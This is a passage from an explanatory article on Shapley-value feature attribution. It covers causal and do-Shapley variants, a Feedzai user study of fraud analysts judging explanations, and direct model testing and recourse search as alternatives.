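The feature being scored is observed, and the others are set by intervention. When breakfast is scored, setting the glucose level by intervention breaks its link to breakfast and diabetes. The size of the breakfast then gives no information about the disease, so it scores zero. Glucose keeps a positive score because a high reading is evidence of diabetes.

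That score still isn't a basis for treatment, because skipping breakfast to lower the reading would not cure the patient. Another version, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the feature being scored. It assigns both glucose and breakfast a score of zero, because neither causes diabetes in this example.

Martin and Haufe object that causal Shapley values give breakfast a negative score too. That score is reasonable as a description of the model, because a well-trained model lowers its prediction after a large breakfast. The cc-Shapley values describe how the features relate to the disease and do not explain any particular trained model.

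They also require a correct causal graph and no hidden common causes. Each feature must have a fixed meaning, which a pixel does not have. The method currently trains two models for every pairing of a feature with a coalition, so it is slow when there are many features. Its scores also generally do not add up to a fixed total.

### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

People may also use scores to decide whether to trust a prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether the choice of Shapley value affects these decisions. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using data on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

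For each case, participants saw the features and the model's risk score. In most reviews, they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a short written explanation. The other reviews served as a control. Participants decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and, if they had seen an explanation, rated its clarity.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from reviews without an explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average for all explanations.

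| What replaces missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values spread evenly over a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal removal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional removal | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that lead to another prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
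| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Confidence was higher in every row, but only some of the increases were clear. The largest came from conditional removal, values that lead to a different prediction, and the average as a baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better.

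People found explanations clearest when each missing feature was drawn separately. This method ignores every link between features, so it can easily produce unrealistic inputs. How clear people find an explanation is therefore a poor check on whether the perturbations are realistic. Standard measures such as deletion tests did not predict clarity or confidence.

The study cannot rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, because the standard errors for the accuracy ratios were between 0.14 and 0.23. Only a few participants were professionals. The study also excluded causal versions, which need strong assumptions and too much computation for a system that must respond within milliseconds. Its result differs from that of the SARFA study, but there the maps gave chess players hints about a solution the engine had already found. Participants in the Feedzai study made many more mistakes when the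 fraud model's score was wrong.

### What justifies an action

The simplest way to answer a question about a particular model is to test the proposed change. An applicant who wants to know whether closing an account would reverse a decision needs the lender to run the model only once, on the application as it would look with the account closed. If closing the account would also shorten the applicant's credit history, the test has to include both changes.

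If nobody has a particular change in mind, a program can try many. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test of whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, and the test should detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of width $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen values, the chance of detecting it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

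and the test never raises a false alarm. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $L\delta$, 20 runs succeed about 99% of the time. For comparison, SHAP in their tabular experiments averaged over 100 rows of data and 500 coalitions, which comes to about 50,000 runs for one explanation. Direct testing becomes expensive when many features may change together. Their example with ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%.

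A program can also find recourse by searching the inputs a person can reach for the nearest one that the model accepts. The search needs accurate constraints, since otherwise the program could recommend an impossible change, such as becoming younger. The program can use attribution scores to choose which features to try first.

Tests of the model cannot show whether the outcome itself would improve. A lender that wants to know whether closing accounts makes people more likely to repay could run a randomised trial or combine existing data with well-supported assumptions about what causes repayment. Atrey and colleagues' experiments on game-playing agents followed the same principle.

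A chess player needs to compare legal moves. An engine does this by searching through each move and the opponent's replies, which accounts for the turn the move uses and for every piece still on the board. In the position with the pawn on f4, it would compare moving the pawn to f5 with White's other legal moves, without evaluating a board where the pawn had disappeared without either side making a move.
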